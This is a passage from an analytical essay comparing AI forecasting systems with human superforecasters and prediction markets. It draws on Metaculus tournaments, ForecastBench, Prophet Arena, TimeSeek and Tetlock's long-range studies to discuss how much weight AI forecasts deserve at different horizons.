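Although the teams were almost level in spring, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot in the individual ranking, and two bots narrowly beat the other Pro. The Pros' advantage was smaller in summer, when, according to Wilson, they took the top four places and six of the top ten.

The ranking makes the spring difference between Pros and bots look larger than it was. It uses peer scores, which compare each forecaster with all the others on the same question. The ten Pros averaged 22.6 points per question, and the highest-ranked bot, GreeneiBot2, averaged 20.5 (interval 14.4 to 26.5). Metaculus also ranks by total rather than average score, so bots that skipped questions ranked lower. Preseen-Chestnut, which answered only 71 of the 99 questions, averaged 23.2 and would have ranked fifth by average score.

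Teamwork probably accounts for some of the remaining difference. The Pros could read each other's forecasts and arguments before a question closed, so each Pro's final number already reflected some of the group's judgement. Taking the median of those numbers adds less than it would for forecasters who had worked alone. Most of the leading bots had separate builders and couldn't see one another's answers. The top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Someone who has one Pro's forecast and one bot's should therefore give the bot somewhat less weight than someone who has ten of each.

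The bot team got worse as it grew beyond about ten members. The decline levelled off at around 50 bots, and the team of all 173 did clearly worse than the top ten. The full team also did worse in summer, when the ten best bots scored −0.26 and all 274 together scored −12.08. Taking the median limits the effect of a few bad members, but it doesn't help when most of the members are bad.

Adding more bots may also contribute little new information, because bots that share a model are likely to share some of its mistakes. Among the outside bot makers who answered a survey about the spring round, the ten highest scorers all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model in their final forecasts, and nine used GPT-5.4. The builder of nostreambot, one of the ten bots on the team, included Grok because its errors had a low correlation with those of the other models.

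How well an AI forecasts also depends on how it is set up. Metaculus ran eight pairs of its own bots that differed only in how much the model reasoned before answering, and the bot that reasoned more won in all eight. With GPT-5.1 the difference was nearly 7 points per question, several times the gap between the Pro and bot teams. Custom systems now also outperform simple ones. Metaculus's basic bots, which run a search and then a prompt of about 30 lines, took first place in Q1 2025 and second in Q2 2025, but by spring 2026 the best of them came 18th. An average of these basic bots should have been given less weight than the selected bot team, even though both are AI forecasts.

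### The Metaculus Cup

Bots can also enter the Metaculus Cup, the site's most popular tournament for people, but they can't win prizes. Each season has about fifty questions, such as who will win Nepal's elections or whether the United States will attack Iran. In spring 2026, people took the top two places and an AI from the start-up Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

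By August 20, a bot called laertes was leading the summer Cup with 661 points, ahead of two people with 621 and 588, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) reports these standings and concludes that AI forecasters are now close to the best human forecasters. A year earlier, De Neufville had written that the best language models couldn't compete with them. He works with Preseen, so he has a stake in the question. In September, AI systems took the top two places, which AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) describes as the first time an AI had won.

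First place is limited evidence of skill because luck strongly affects who wins a tournament of about fifty questions, and the winner is the best of a large field rather than a typical member of it. Basic bots have done much worse. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the Metaculus bot running Claude 4.5 Sonnet came 33rd in the spring Cup, which had 1,130 human entrants. That put it in the top 3%, but many entrants answered only a few questions. Among the 54 forecasters who answered more than three quarters of the questions, 33rd place was below the middle.

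The Cup still adds to the evidence from the Pro rounds because it had a different group of human forecasters and its result supports the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which compares AI with another group of elite forecasters, also supports it. Together, these results make it hard to justify giving one of the best custom AI systems a very low weight on short-range questions.

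### Updating, longer horizons and "what if" questions

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that Metaculus's questions are all short-term, which limits the conclusions anyone can draw. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in how these contests turn out, but the objection is sound. No question in the spring round ran beyond May, so a tie there doesn't rule out either side being much better at forecasting three years ahead. The spring report also doesn't compare questions that resolved within a week with those that took four months, which might at least have shown the beginning of a trend.

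The Pro rounds also don't test updating, which is most of a forecaster's work on a long question. Metaculus scores the forecast that stands when a question closes, so each team gets one scored forecast per question. People who rely on a forecast want it to change as news arrives. A bot can easily rerun its search every hour, which should help when the news matters. Good Judgment argues that people are better at ignoring news that doesn't. It describes a case in which market prices moved although the Federal Reserve had given no signal. Superforecasters barely changed their forecast and turned out to be right, while an AI that followed market prices would have changed its forecast. This is a single example from an interested party. Metaculus has a separate tournament, Market Pulse, that requires bots to keep updating.

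Ordinary tournament questions also ask only what will happen. Many decisions depend on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic win in the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Researchers Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters. Matching human forecasters on ordinary questions is therefore a poor reason to give AI equal weight on conditional ones.

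Causal questions are even harder to score. If a party wins an election because the economy is already weak, and the economy then stays weak, a correct conditional forecast doesn't show whether the party's victory caused any harm, and nobody can rerun the election to find out. The institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it again many times. They can then compare the true effect of the change with an AI's forecast. A game is much simpler than an economy, but the experiment could show whether an AI that is good at ordinary forecasts is less accurate on conditional or causal questions.

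## ForecastBench: data series, market questions and the price shown to forecasters

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, collects forecasts for dates up to ten years away, while the spring Metaculus round covered only a few months. It scores questions about data series separately from questions about other events. Its first round was in July 2024, and a new one normally opens every two weeks. So far it has produced a good deal of evidence about question type but much less about horizon.

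### How the benchmark works

Software writes the dataset questions by filling in templates from public data. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) gives examples from September 2025, such as whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a world record a month later. Forecasters give a separate probability for each of up to eight dates. One question from the first round, printed in *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), is whether the average temperature at the weather station in Abbeville, France, will be higher on each date than on the day the forecasts were due. One conflict database supplied half of the original question pool, but each round draws equally from every source.

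The market questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and forecasters give one probability for the final outcome. Some questions may take years to resolve, such as whether the Cavendish banana will fall below half of world banana exports before 2035. Under the original rules, forecasts on open questions get a provisional score based on their distance from the platform's latest crowd forecast. Someone who rightly disagrees with the crowd therefore scores badly until the crowd moves toward their view or the question resolves, so provisional scores can't show that anyone forecasts distant events better than the crowd.

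The superforecaster baseline comes from a single exercise in July 2024. The institute recruited 39 superforecasters and 500 members of the public to forecast 200 questions, 90 of them from markets. Each superforecaster started with 20 questions, or nearly 100 probabilities counting each date separately. Halfway through the nine-day exercise, the superforecasters moved to a group stage, where they could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The baseline is the median forecast on each question, from an average of eight people.

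People also saw the market price from the day the institute built the question set, about ten days before the deadline. The institute tested its AI models with and without that price. The Brier scores below are from the first round.

| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| General public (median) | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
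| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shown the price | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not shown the price | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

Superforecasters were clearly ahead of the models on both types of question, and their overall lead is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). Showing Claude the market price reduced its error on market questions by about a fifth. The models were weaker still on pairs of events, where they had to give the probability that both, only one, or neither would happen. The best model scored 0.130 on a set that included these pairs, against 0.076 for the superforecasters. The institute calculated the human answers for pairs by treating the two events as independent, which probably understates how well people could have done.

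### Which horizons have resolved

The next table gives the resolution dates for the superforecasters' dataset forecasts and for the set from May 2026, when the AI company Cassi entered the system that later ranked above the superforecasters on market questions.

| Horizon | Superforecasters' round | Cassi's round |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | July 28, 2024 | May 17, 2026 |
| 30 days | August 20, 2024 | June 9, 2026 |
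| 90 days | October 19, 2024 | August 8, 2026 |
| 180 days | January 17, 2025 | November 6, 2026 |
| 1 year | July 21, 2025 | May 10, 2027 |
| 3 years | July 21, 2027 | May 9, 2029 |
| 5 years | July 20, 2029 | May 9, 2031 |
| 10 years | July 19, 2034 | May 7, 2036 |

One-year forecasts are therefore the longest dataset forecasts that anyone can score today. Karger and colleagues average the results over the first four horizons, so their scores don't show whether the superforecasters' lead grew or shrank between one week and six months. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a reanalysis of the benchmark's public data, counts 521 scored dataset forecasts for the superforecasters in August 2026, up from 422 in the original paper. The one-year results, which arrived after that paper, probably explain the increase. Anyone could use the same data to compare people and models at each horizon up to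 a year.

Such a comparison would be less precise than one based on 521 independent forecasts, because these forecasts come from only about 110 questions. If inflation jumps, the forecasts for 90 days, 180 days and a year may all be wrong. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their significance tests treat questions as independent.

The three-year and ten-year answers may also show less about long-range forecasting skill than their horizons suggest. Nobody can predict the weather in Abbeville on a particular day in 2034, so a good forecast depends on seasonal averages and on how warm the starting day was. A model that makes such forecasts well hasn't shown that it can predict a war or a new technology ten years ahead. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) built a version of the benchmark inside the strategy game Freeciv, partly because real outcomes take so long to arrive.

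### Comparing people in 2024 with AI in 2026

The superforecasters and the newest AI systems answered no questions in common, so the institute must adjust their scores for difficulty. On dataset questions, it estimates an effect for each question and each forecaster at the same time. If the superforecasters beat an older model by 0.02 in 2024, and a new system beat that same model by 0.02 in 2026, the method would rate the superforecasters and the new system as equal.

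That conclusion is wrong if the older model now forecasts less well, for example because its knowledge is two years out of date. The institute limits this problem by leaving models out of the difficulty estimate once they are more than a year past their training cutoff. But comparing 2024 with 2026 then requires a chain of several models, and each step adds error.

Market questions need no such chain. For entries that may use tools, the institute takes the entry's Brier score and subtracts that of the market price on the day forecasts were due. On the 57 market questions from the 2024 round that had resolved by August 2026, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, for an adjusted score of −0.0173. A negative score means they beat the market. Comparing this with a 2026 score assumes that the market was equally hard to beat in both years.

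The public leaderboard converts adjusted scores into a "Brier Index", which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as (1 − √Brier) × 100. Always forecasting 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. Before converting a market score, the institute adds back the market's average Brier score over all resolved questions. That average rose by 37% between April and August 2026 as harder questions were added. As a result, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts and adjusted score had not changed.

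This also affects claims about relative error. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* calculated in April that the best AI's error on market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters'. If the August average were added back instead, the same difference in adjusted scores would make the AI's error about a third larger. The adjusted scores are a better guide to the size of the gap.

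### From a human lead to rough parity

By October 2025, the superforecasters' overall lead was 0.020 on the adjusted Brier score, and GPT-4.5 was the closest model. The lead had fallen to 0.017 by early 2026, after the institute had let outside teams enter systems with search and other tools. In March, Kučinskas and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and projected parity for May 2027, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to May 2028. AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. On June 29, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, and on July 16 the institute announced that AI had probably reached parity overall.

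Dataset questions suit language models because much of the work is looking up figures and calculating base rates. Software can build a statistical model for every share price and riot count, which a person with 100 probabilities to fill in can't do. Many market questions call for judgement about new, one-off events, so the Forecasting Research Institute regarded them as in some ways a better test of human-like skill, which is why Cassi's result drew so much attention.

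*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, describes an earlier version of Cassi's system. The system broke each question into smaller ones, searched for recent information, collected forecasts from several models and had another model review the reasoning. On market questions, it then compared the forecast with the market price, and a model could revise the forecast if the two were far apart. This step improved the Brier score by nearly 0.01, more than half of the 0.017 gap that then separated Cassi from the superforecasters. According to the institute, the current system has a similar design, so its lead on market questions probably comes partly from using the market price.

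The institute tested whether Cassi and the superforecasters differed in overall accuracy and got a one-sided p-value of 0.41. This is consistent with equal accuracy but doesn't prove it, as with the 2026 Metaculus rounds. The p-values for the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. The overall score gives the superforecasters' 57 market questions as much weight as their 521 dataset forecasts, so a few surprising outcomes could change the ranking.

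The table of dates shows that when the institute announced parity in July, only Cassi's 7-day and 30-day dataset forecasts had come due, whereas the superforecasters' score included forecasts up to a year ahead. The adjustment allows for harder questions, but it can't show how Cassi would have done at six months or a year. The institute also publishes a preliminary leaderboard, on which 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters in July. That board covers only dataset questions and usually adds entries about ten days after submission, when only their 7-day forecasts can have resolved. These results support giving AI a high weight on data series over the next month, but they don't settle what weight it should get at longer horizons.

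The institute itself warned that it had last collected superforecasts in 2024, that the statistical link to that year becomes less reliable over time, and that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially. It promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, along with updated dataset questions and questions that ask for quantiles, such as the value a figure has a 95% chance of staying below. Alexander, writing on November 19 after talking to people at the institute, still cited the July ForecastBench announcement and the Metaculus Cup as evidence that AI equals or beats the best human forecasters.

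### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, replied eight days after the announcement, and several of its points hold up.

Its main criticism is that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays fixed. The superforecasters of 2024 couldn't use the AI tools of 2026, and a new group might do better. But the fixed baseline could also favor the human forecasters. If AI-assisted traders have made markets more accurate since 2024, beating the market by a given margin is harder now.

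Good Judgment also says that the superforecasters worked "largely alone", with little updating. This is only partly right, because Karger and colleagues describe a group stage in the second half of the exercise. But the superforecasters didn't work in standing teams or revise their forecasts over the following months. Good Judgment says that even its most basic paid projects use at least 16 superforecasters per question, twice the average in ForecastBench. The baseline therefore measures a brief, one-off effort by skilled people, and anyone who commissions a full team should give that team's forecasts somewhat more weight than ForecastBench implies.

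Another objection is that some "market" questions resemble dataset questions. Good Judgment points out that they include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A forecaster can approach both with historical data, so AI parity on market questions is weak evidence of parity on a new geopolitical crisis. The amount of relevant data available for a question is a better basis for setting a weight than where the question came from.

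Similarly, specialist models already exist for some of the dataset questions. Good Judgment notes that nobody would hire superforecasters to predict next month's temperature in a city, because meteorological models already do it. A language model that beats people on such a question may still be worse than the specialist model. If it is, the specialist model should get most of the weight.

Good Judgment's last objection is that AI systems copy market prices, which the institute had already reported. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. It gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and half of its forecasts were within 0.5 percentage points of the price. Good Judgment suspects that other systems do the same with live prices. It also cited Metaculus's statement that Pros led AI by a large margin in every round, but the lead was a quarter of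 a point in Wilson's summer results, which came out later.

### A test on Federal Reserve decisions

Good Judgment's best outside evidence is a *Financial Times* test that compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. The newspaper backtested the AI on meetings since November 2024, with controls to keep the model from knowing the outcomes. In Good Judgment's account, the AI matched the market but didn't beat it. According to the AI's explanation of its forecast for April 2026, it "relied heavily on market-based trackers". The newspaper concluded that the system couldn't yet identify where the market was wrong. Any leaked information would have helped the AI, so leakage can't explain why it didn't beat the market.

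The superforecasters were 30% more accurate on average than futures prices in 2024 and 2025, according to an earlier *Financial Times* analysis quoted in Good Judgment's *Alternative data*. Before the Fed's September 2025 meeting, they gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was at one point below 90%. The Fed cut rates, but one correct forecast is weak evidence of skill. Their Brier score was only 0.006 better than a forecast of 92% would have earned, and it would have been 0.15 worse if the Fed had held rates.

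The Fed makes eight scheduled decisions a year, so the test covers little more than a dozen, all forecast at short range. It is still a useful warning that an AI relying on market trackers may add little information beyond the market price.

### Does anyone beat the market?

Dominus compared 527 ForecastBench entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions, to see whether any was better than the market. For each entry, Dominus calculated the average difference between its Brier score and the market's, then resampled the questions 2,000 times to see how much that average could vary by luck. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

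The correction matters because some entries will look good by chance. About 90 entries weren't clearly worse than the market. If none of these had a real advantage, about two would still pass an uncorrected test. The two that passed were Cassi, with an adjusted score of −0.0220 (p = 0.004), and the superforecasters, with −0.0173 (p = 0.017).

Dominus argues that neither result needs the correction because other people had singled out Cassi and the superforecasters before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who have been the human benchmark from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, which the institute singled out for doing so well on the same leaderboard, partly on the same questions. As with the winner of the Metaculus Cup, some of Cassi's lead is likely luck, so its true advantage is probably smaller than 0.022. Cassi's lead over the superforecasters is only 0.005,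 and each score's 95% interval extends at least 0.015 either way.

Dominus describes the 442 entries as worse than the price they were shown, but the test compares them with the price on the deadline, which is about ten days newer. On 3,175 questions where both prices are known, the newer one has a Brier score of 0.077 and the older one 0.084. Someone who submitted the older price would get a Brier Index of 70.9. Of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard, 204 did no better than that and the other quarter scored higher, though this count doesn't adjust for luck.

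The institute's own models mostly use simple prompts and no search. Without the price, their median index on market questions was 51.5, barely better than always forecasting 50%. Seeing the price raised it to 68.1, still below the 70.9 they would have scored by repeating the price, so on average their changes to the price made the forecasts worse.

### Using a forecast when a price is available

The 442 entries that lost to the market could still improve on the market price when combined with it, and so deserve some weight. Vaticinus Research (2026), a firm that builds forecasting systems, tested this in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, using 370,972 resolved forecasts from 25 ForecastBench rounds. It fitted one statistical model that predicts outcomes from the shown price alone and another that also uses the AI's forecast. The second model's improvement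 in average log score measures how much information the AI's forecast adds. Any extra variable improves the fit slightly by chance, on average by 1/(2N) for N questions, so Vaticinus subtracted that amount.

The language models added about 0.001 on the log score, with no upward trend between 2024 and 2026. The superforecasters added about 0.09 in their one round. A gain of 0.09 is like raising the probability of what happened from 60% to 66%, while a gain of 0.001 barely changes it. On the same 56 questions, the superforecasters added 0.084 and the models made the forecast slightly worse. The 95% interval for that difference runs from 0.004 to 0.177, so its size is very uncertain.

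Part of the difference probably arises because the superforecasters could use news from the days after the institute recorded the price, while most of the models had no search. On those 56 questions, the superforecasters' median scored 0.087 and the shown price 0.131, a lead of 0.044. Dominus's comparison with the price on the deadline, on nearly the same questions, gives a lead of only 0.017, so more than half of the apparent human advantage over the price disappears when the price is up to date.

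For someone who already has a current price from an active market, the best weight for a language model without search is close to zero. The superforecasters deserve some weight, judging by one round. The evidence on AI systems with search is mixed. Outside entries, many of which used search, added an average of 0.004 in Vaticinus's analysis, but nearly all of that came from a single round. Cassi's result suggests that the best systems can add more, at least on questions that resolve within about three months, the range that covers all of Cassi's scored market questions.

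A system like Cassi's may already have moved its forecast toward the market price, in which case averaging the two would count the market twice. It would be better to get the system's unadjusted forecast and choose the weight directly, or to consider using the adjusted forecast instead of the price.

Dominus found that forecasters did best relative to the market when the price was close to 50%, and worst when it was close to 0 or 100%. About half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0 or 100%. If the price is 3%, an AI forecast of 10% is more likely to be noise than insight, and a combiner should mostly ignore it. The combiner should give more weight to the same model's forecast when it disagrees with a price of 50%. The effect of price was less than half as large among the 90 entries that weren't clearly worse than the market, so the weight on a strong forecaster should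 depend less on the price.

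## Records of accuracy from hours to decades ahead

The most detailed records of accuracy by horizon come from prediction markets, which quote a price at every moment until the answer is known. Researchers can ask a model for forecasts at several points in that period and compare each forecast with the market price at the time. Records that span years are much rarer, and all of them cover only human forecasts.

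### The last hours and days

Prophet Arena, the live benchmark behind *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, takes its events from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange where people bet on things such as elections, sports and economic figures. It schedules each forecast halfway between the previous one and the event's close. If the first comes 30 days ahead, the next come at 15 days, about a week and so on. In that case, half of the forecasts made more than three hours before the close fall in the last two days. Every model receives the same search results and current market prices.

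The benchmark groups forecasts by the time left before resolution. At the longest lead times, several leading models had better Brier scores than the market. As the event approached, the market improved faster than the models and ended with the best scores. The main results leave out the final three hours, when scores mostly reflect access to the latest information, such as the state of play in a live match.

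Averaging over all the other lead times hides this crossover between GPT-5 and the market. On 1,367 events, GPT-5 scored 0.184, the market 0.187, Grok 4 0.189 and Claude Sonnet 4 0.194. The 95% intervals extend about 0.006 either way, so GPT-5 and the market were effectively level overall.

*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) measured the crossover by having ten models forecast 150 Kalshi markets at five stages of each market's life, from 1% to 99% of the way between opening and close. The models could search the web but didn't see the prices. The table compares their Brier scores (lower is better) with the market's. The days remaining are calculated for a market of the median length, 89 days.

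| Share of market's life elapsed | Days left | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Median of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88 | 17% lower | 9% lower | 3% higher |
| 25% | 67 | 6% lower | 10% higher | 18% higher |
| 50% | 45 | 14% higher | 34% higher | 48% higher |
| 75% | 22 | 17% higher | 60% higher | 65% higher |
| 99% | 1 | 83% higher | 96% higher | 95% higher |

Four of the ten models beat the market at the first stage, only Claude did at the second, and none did after that. Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so the exact point at which the market overtook the models is uncertain.

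The percentages also exaggerate the late gap, because markets usually have small errors just before they close. If the market's Brier score were 0.20 at the start and 0.04 on the last day, Claude would score about 0.167 and 0.073, which is 0.033 better at the start and 0.033 worse at the end.

### Why the market overtakes the models

One explanation is that prices absorb breaking news faster than models do, and the *TimeSeek* results partly support this. Web search improved the models' skill score (1 minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the market's) by an average of 0.06 at the first stage and 1.18 at the last. Recent news therefore mattered far more near the close, and the models still trailed the market after searching.

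Slow access to news can't fully explain the result in Prophet Arena, because the prompt contained the current price and a model could have matched the market by repeating it. But the models tended to give less extreme probabilities than the market, and Llama 4 Scout did so even when the price was close to certainty. If events priced at 97% happen 97% of the time, a forecast of 90% has an expected Brier score about 17% worse than the market's. Such caution hurts accuracy most near the close, when many prices are extreme.

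Thin early trading is another plausible cause. Half of the *TimeSeek* markets attracted less than about $35,000 in total, so the opening prices may have reflected the views of only a few people. Nobody has tested this directly by comparing heavily and thinly traded markets at the same stage. If thin trading is the cause, an AI forecast deserves more weight when a market is new, even if the event is only days away. The *TimeSeek* markets lasted between 2 and 337 days, so the halfway point could be one day or more than five months before the close. The results therefore show the effect of a market's age better than the effect of the time left until it closes.

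Some of the models' early lead in *TimeSeek* may also come from hindsight. Lee and colleagues kept only markets that resolved after October 2025, the latest training cutoff among the models. But an 89-day market that resolved in mid-December opened in mid-September, so a model trained on text from October would have had news that the opening price couldn't reflect. This advantage would disappear at later stages, which matches the pattern in the table. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing each model with the last market price on or before its training cutoff. Prophet Arena asks about events that haven't happened yet, so hindsight can't explain the crossover there.

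The mix of questions matters too, since markets that run for months may cover different subjects from those that run for days. The mix can't explain the decline in *TimeSeek*, which uses the same 150 markets at every stage. In Prophet Arena, where most events are about sports, it affects the size of the models' advantage. GPT-5 led the market by 0.009 on 816 events, and by 0.021 on a set of 152 events divided equally among sports, entertainment, politics and everything else.

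That result suggests that models do relatively badly on sports, but *TimeSeek* suggests the opposite. Claude's error was 29% lower than the market's on sports, but 38% higher on politics and 61% higher on financial markets. With only 30 markets in each category, these figures are too uncertain to use for setting weights by subject.

The market price is a better guide to Claude's relative accuracy than the time left until the close. When the price was within 10 points of 50%, Claude's error was 30% lower than the market's, but when it was within 10 points of 0 or 100%, Claude's error was 69% higher. When Claude and the market differed by more than 20 points, Claude was closer to the outcome in 81% of the 68 cases with a price near 50%, but in only 20% of the 81 cases with a price near 0 or 100%. Dominus found a similar pattern in ForecastBench. Prices also tend to become more extreme as the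 close approaches, so some of the apparent effect of time may be due to price. Comparing early and late forecasts at the same price would separate the two effects.

*TimeSeek* also reports correlations of 0.19 to 0.41 between the size of a model's errors and the size of the market's. The Bates–Granger formula needs correlations that account for the direction of errors as well as their size, so these can't be used in it directly. On a yes-or-no question, two forecasts between 0 and 100% always miss in the same direction. If the sizes of each forecaster's errors average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.25, a correlation of 0.3 between the sizes corresponds to about 0.71 in the formula. The model could still deserve substantial weight, but the combination would improve accuracy much less than if the formula's correlation were 0.3.

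### A market price is not a panel of superforecasters

A model that beats an early market price hasn't necessarily beaten skilled human forecasters. The price depends on who has traded so far and how much money they risked, and traders, unlike members of a superforecaster panel, aren't selected for past accuracy.

How AI forecasters compare with humans depends on which humans they are measured against. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters*, Lu (2025) found that on 464 Metaculus questions, the best models appeared to be more accurate than the crowd but were significantly less accurate than a group of superforecasters. AI systems have improved since then and have roughly matched superforecasters on ForecastBench.

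The results in the *TimeSeek* table apply to choosing between an AI forecast and the current market price, so they can't supply the weights for combining an AI forecast with a panel's. They support relying mostly on the price in the last days before an event, and giving a strong model substantial weight in a new market whose price is near 50%.

### Weeks and months: accuracy and updating

Over periods of months, the skill of the human forecaster can matter more than the horizon. In the Good Judgment tournaments, for example, superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than ordinary forecasters were 100 days ahead. An AI system that matches ordinary forecasters at 100 days could therefore still be much less accurate than superforecasters at 300. A single curve of human accuracy by time remaining would hide that difference.

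Forecasters on long-range questions also have time to change their minds. More accurate forecasters tend to be better at revising their probabilities in response to evidence, according to the shorter-range research reviewed by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. This correlation doesn't show how much updating itself improves accuracy.

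Forecasts can need updating even when there is no news. If an event has a steady 10% chance of happening each month, the chance that it happens within a year is 72%. After six months without it, the chance that it happens in the remaining six is 47%, and with one month left it is 10%. A forecaster who stays at 72% gets further from the right answer each month. If a new AI forecast is averaged with a human forecast made months earlier, the two would therefore differ because of their age as well as any difference in skill.

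In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) tested how models respond to news. They built 1,613 pairs of Metaculus questions and news items, using forecasters' comments as clues to when new information had appeared. Each model made one forecast as of the question's opening date and another as of the later date, with the news item added. Yuan and colleagues compared the change between these two forecasts with the change in the Metaculus community's forecast.

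The models often adjusted their forecasts in the right direction but by too little, and they sometimes adjusted them in the wrong direction. In one illustration, people raise their forecast from 60% to 65% after supportive news, while a model drops to 55%. Models with extra reasoning training did better than comparable models without it, but agreement with the crowd on direction was still low. A combined forecast that includes a model that reacts this way will respond too slowly to important news.

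The test probably exaggerates the problem. The community's forecast could reflect everything that had happened since the question opened, while the model saw a single news item, so the model had less reason to change its forecast. In one of the two methods, the model also gave its probability on a scale from 1 to 10, so it could move by 0 or 10 percentage points but not by the 5 points in the example.

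The models were also small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and much weaker than the leading systems of 2026. Prophet Arena gives a little evidence of a related weakness in larger models, which gave less extreme probabilities than the market when the price was close to certainty. But that could be because they avoid extreme probabilities in general, not because they respond slowly to news.

Yuan and colleagues also measured accuracy against the crowd's forecast rather than the outcome. This avoids penalising a sensible 20% forecast because the event happened, but a model counts as wrong when it correctly ignores news to which the crowd overreacts. Measuring whether updating improves accuracy would require scoring forecasts from before and after the news against the outcomes of many questions.

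### Years and decades: nuclear weapons and borders

Researchers can rarely score old long-range predictions. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that many are too vague to check. Others depend on information that is no longer available, for example because nobody kept measuring the quantity being predicted.

Tetlock and colleagues had an unusual set of precise forecasts, made in 1988 and 1997, of the probability that an event would happen within 5, 10 and 25 years. The last outcomes became known in 2022. Some forecasts were about whether a country would openly declare itself a nuclear power after at least one test explosion. Others were about whether a country's borders would change or it would lose territory to a secessionist movement. Tetlock chose both topics because change in them is slow and uncommon, which gave long-range forecasters a reasonable chance of being accurate.

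The 1988 group had 13 people, four of them nuclear specialists. The 1997 group had 34, including 11 nuclear specialists and nine specialists in borders and secession. Most of the others were well-educated generalists. The forecasters took about an hour to assess 21 possible nuclear powers and chose probabilities in steps of 10 percentage points. They had to round very small chances down to zero or up to 10%, so 65% of all their answers were zero.

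The table gives their average Brier scores. The base-rate forecast assigns every country the event's frequency in the sample. Nobody could have known that frequency in advance, so it is a demanding comparison.

| Topic | Horizon | How often it happened | Base-rate forecast | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
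| Nuclear weapons | 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders and secession | 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders and secession | 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders and secession | 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Nuclear specialists still had about half the error of the base-rate forecast at 25 years. They gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that became declared nuclear powers in that time and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% from the non-specialists. Specialist knowledge made no difference to forecasts about borders, where both groups had about a third less error than the base rate at 5 and 10 years but only about an eighth less at 25.

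Skill therefore faded at different speeds on the two topics. In Tetlock's earlier work on forecasts of one to five years, specialists had trouble beating base rates on changes of leader, policy changes and economic indicators. The nuclear specialists did better over 25 years than those specialists did over five, so in these studies the subject mattered more than the horizon. A long horizon alone is a poor reason to replace an expert's forecast with a historical frequency, whether a person or an AI supplies that frequency.

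The evidence for the nuclear specialists is narrow, though. All the positive outcomes came from India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues report a significant advantage (p < 0.001), but their test treats 126 combinations of country, survey and horizon as separate observations, and many of these overlap. For example, North Korea's first test in 2006 determined the outcome of the 10-year forecast from 1997 and the 25-year forecasts from both surveys.

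The specialists' lead survived several checks against the possible objections that they were lucky or that most of the countries were easy to rule out. It remained when Tetlock and colleagues counted Iran as a nuclear power, and when they counted only the hardest cases. But the result still depends on a single period of history, and on questions that the researchers selected so that forecasters would have a chance.

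### Combining forecasts at 25 years

Averaging forecasts helped at every horizon, and most at 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues also tested a more complex method that starts from the base rate and is meant to recover the different information each forecaster holds. It performed best at 5 and 10 years, but a simple average was slightly better at 25.

They suggest that forecasters disagreed at 5 and 10 years partly because the forecasters knew different things, whereas disagreement at 25 years was mostly random. If so, extremizing a combined forecast (pushing it away from the base rate) makes less sense at very long range, because the forecasters have little separate evidence to combine. This fits the theory behind extremizing, but it comes from one small dataset, and the difference between the methods was small.

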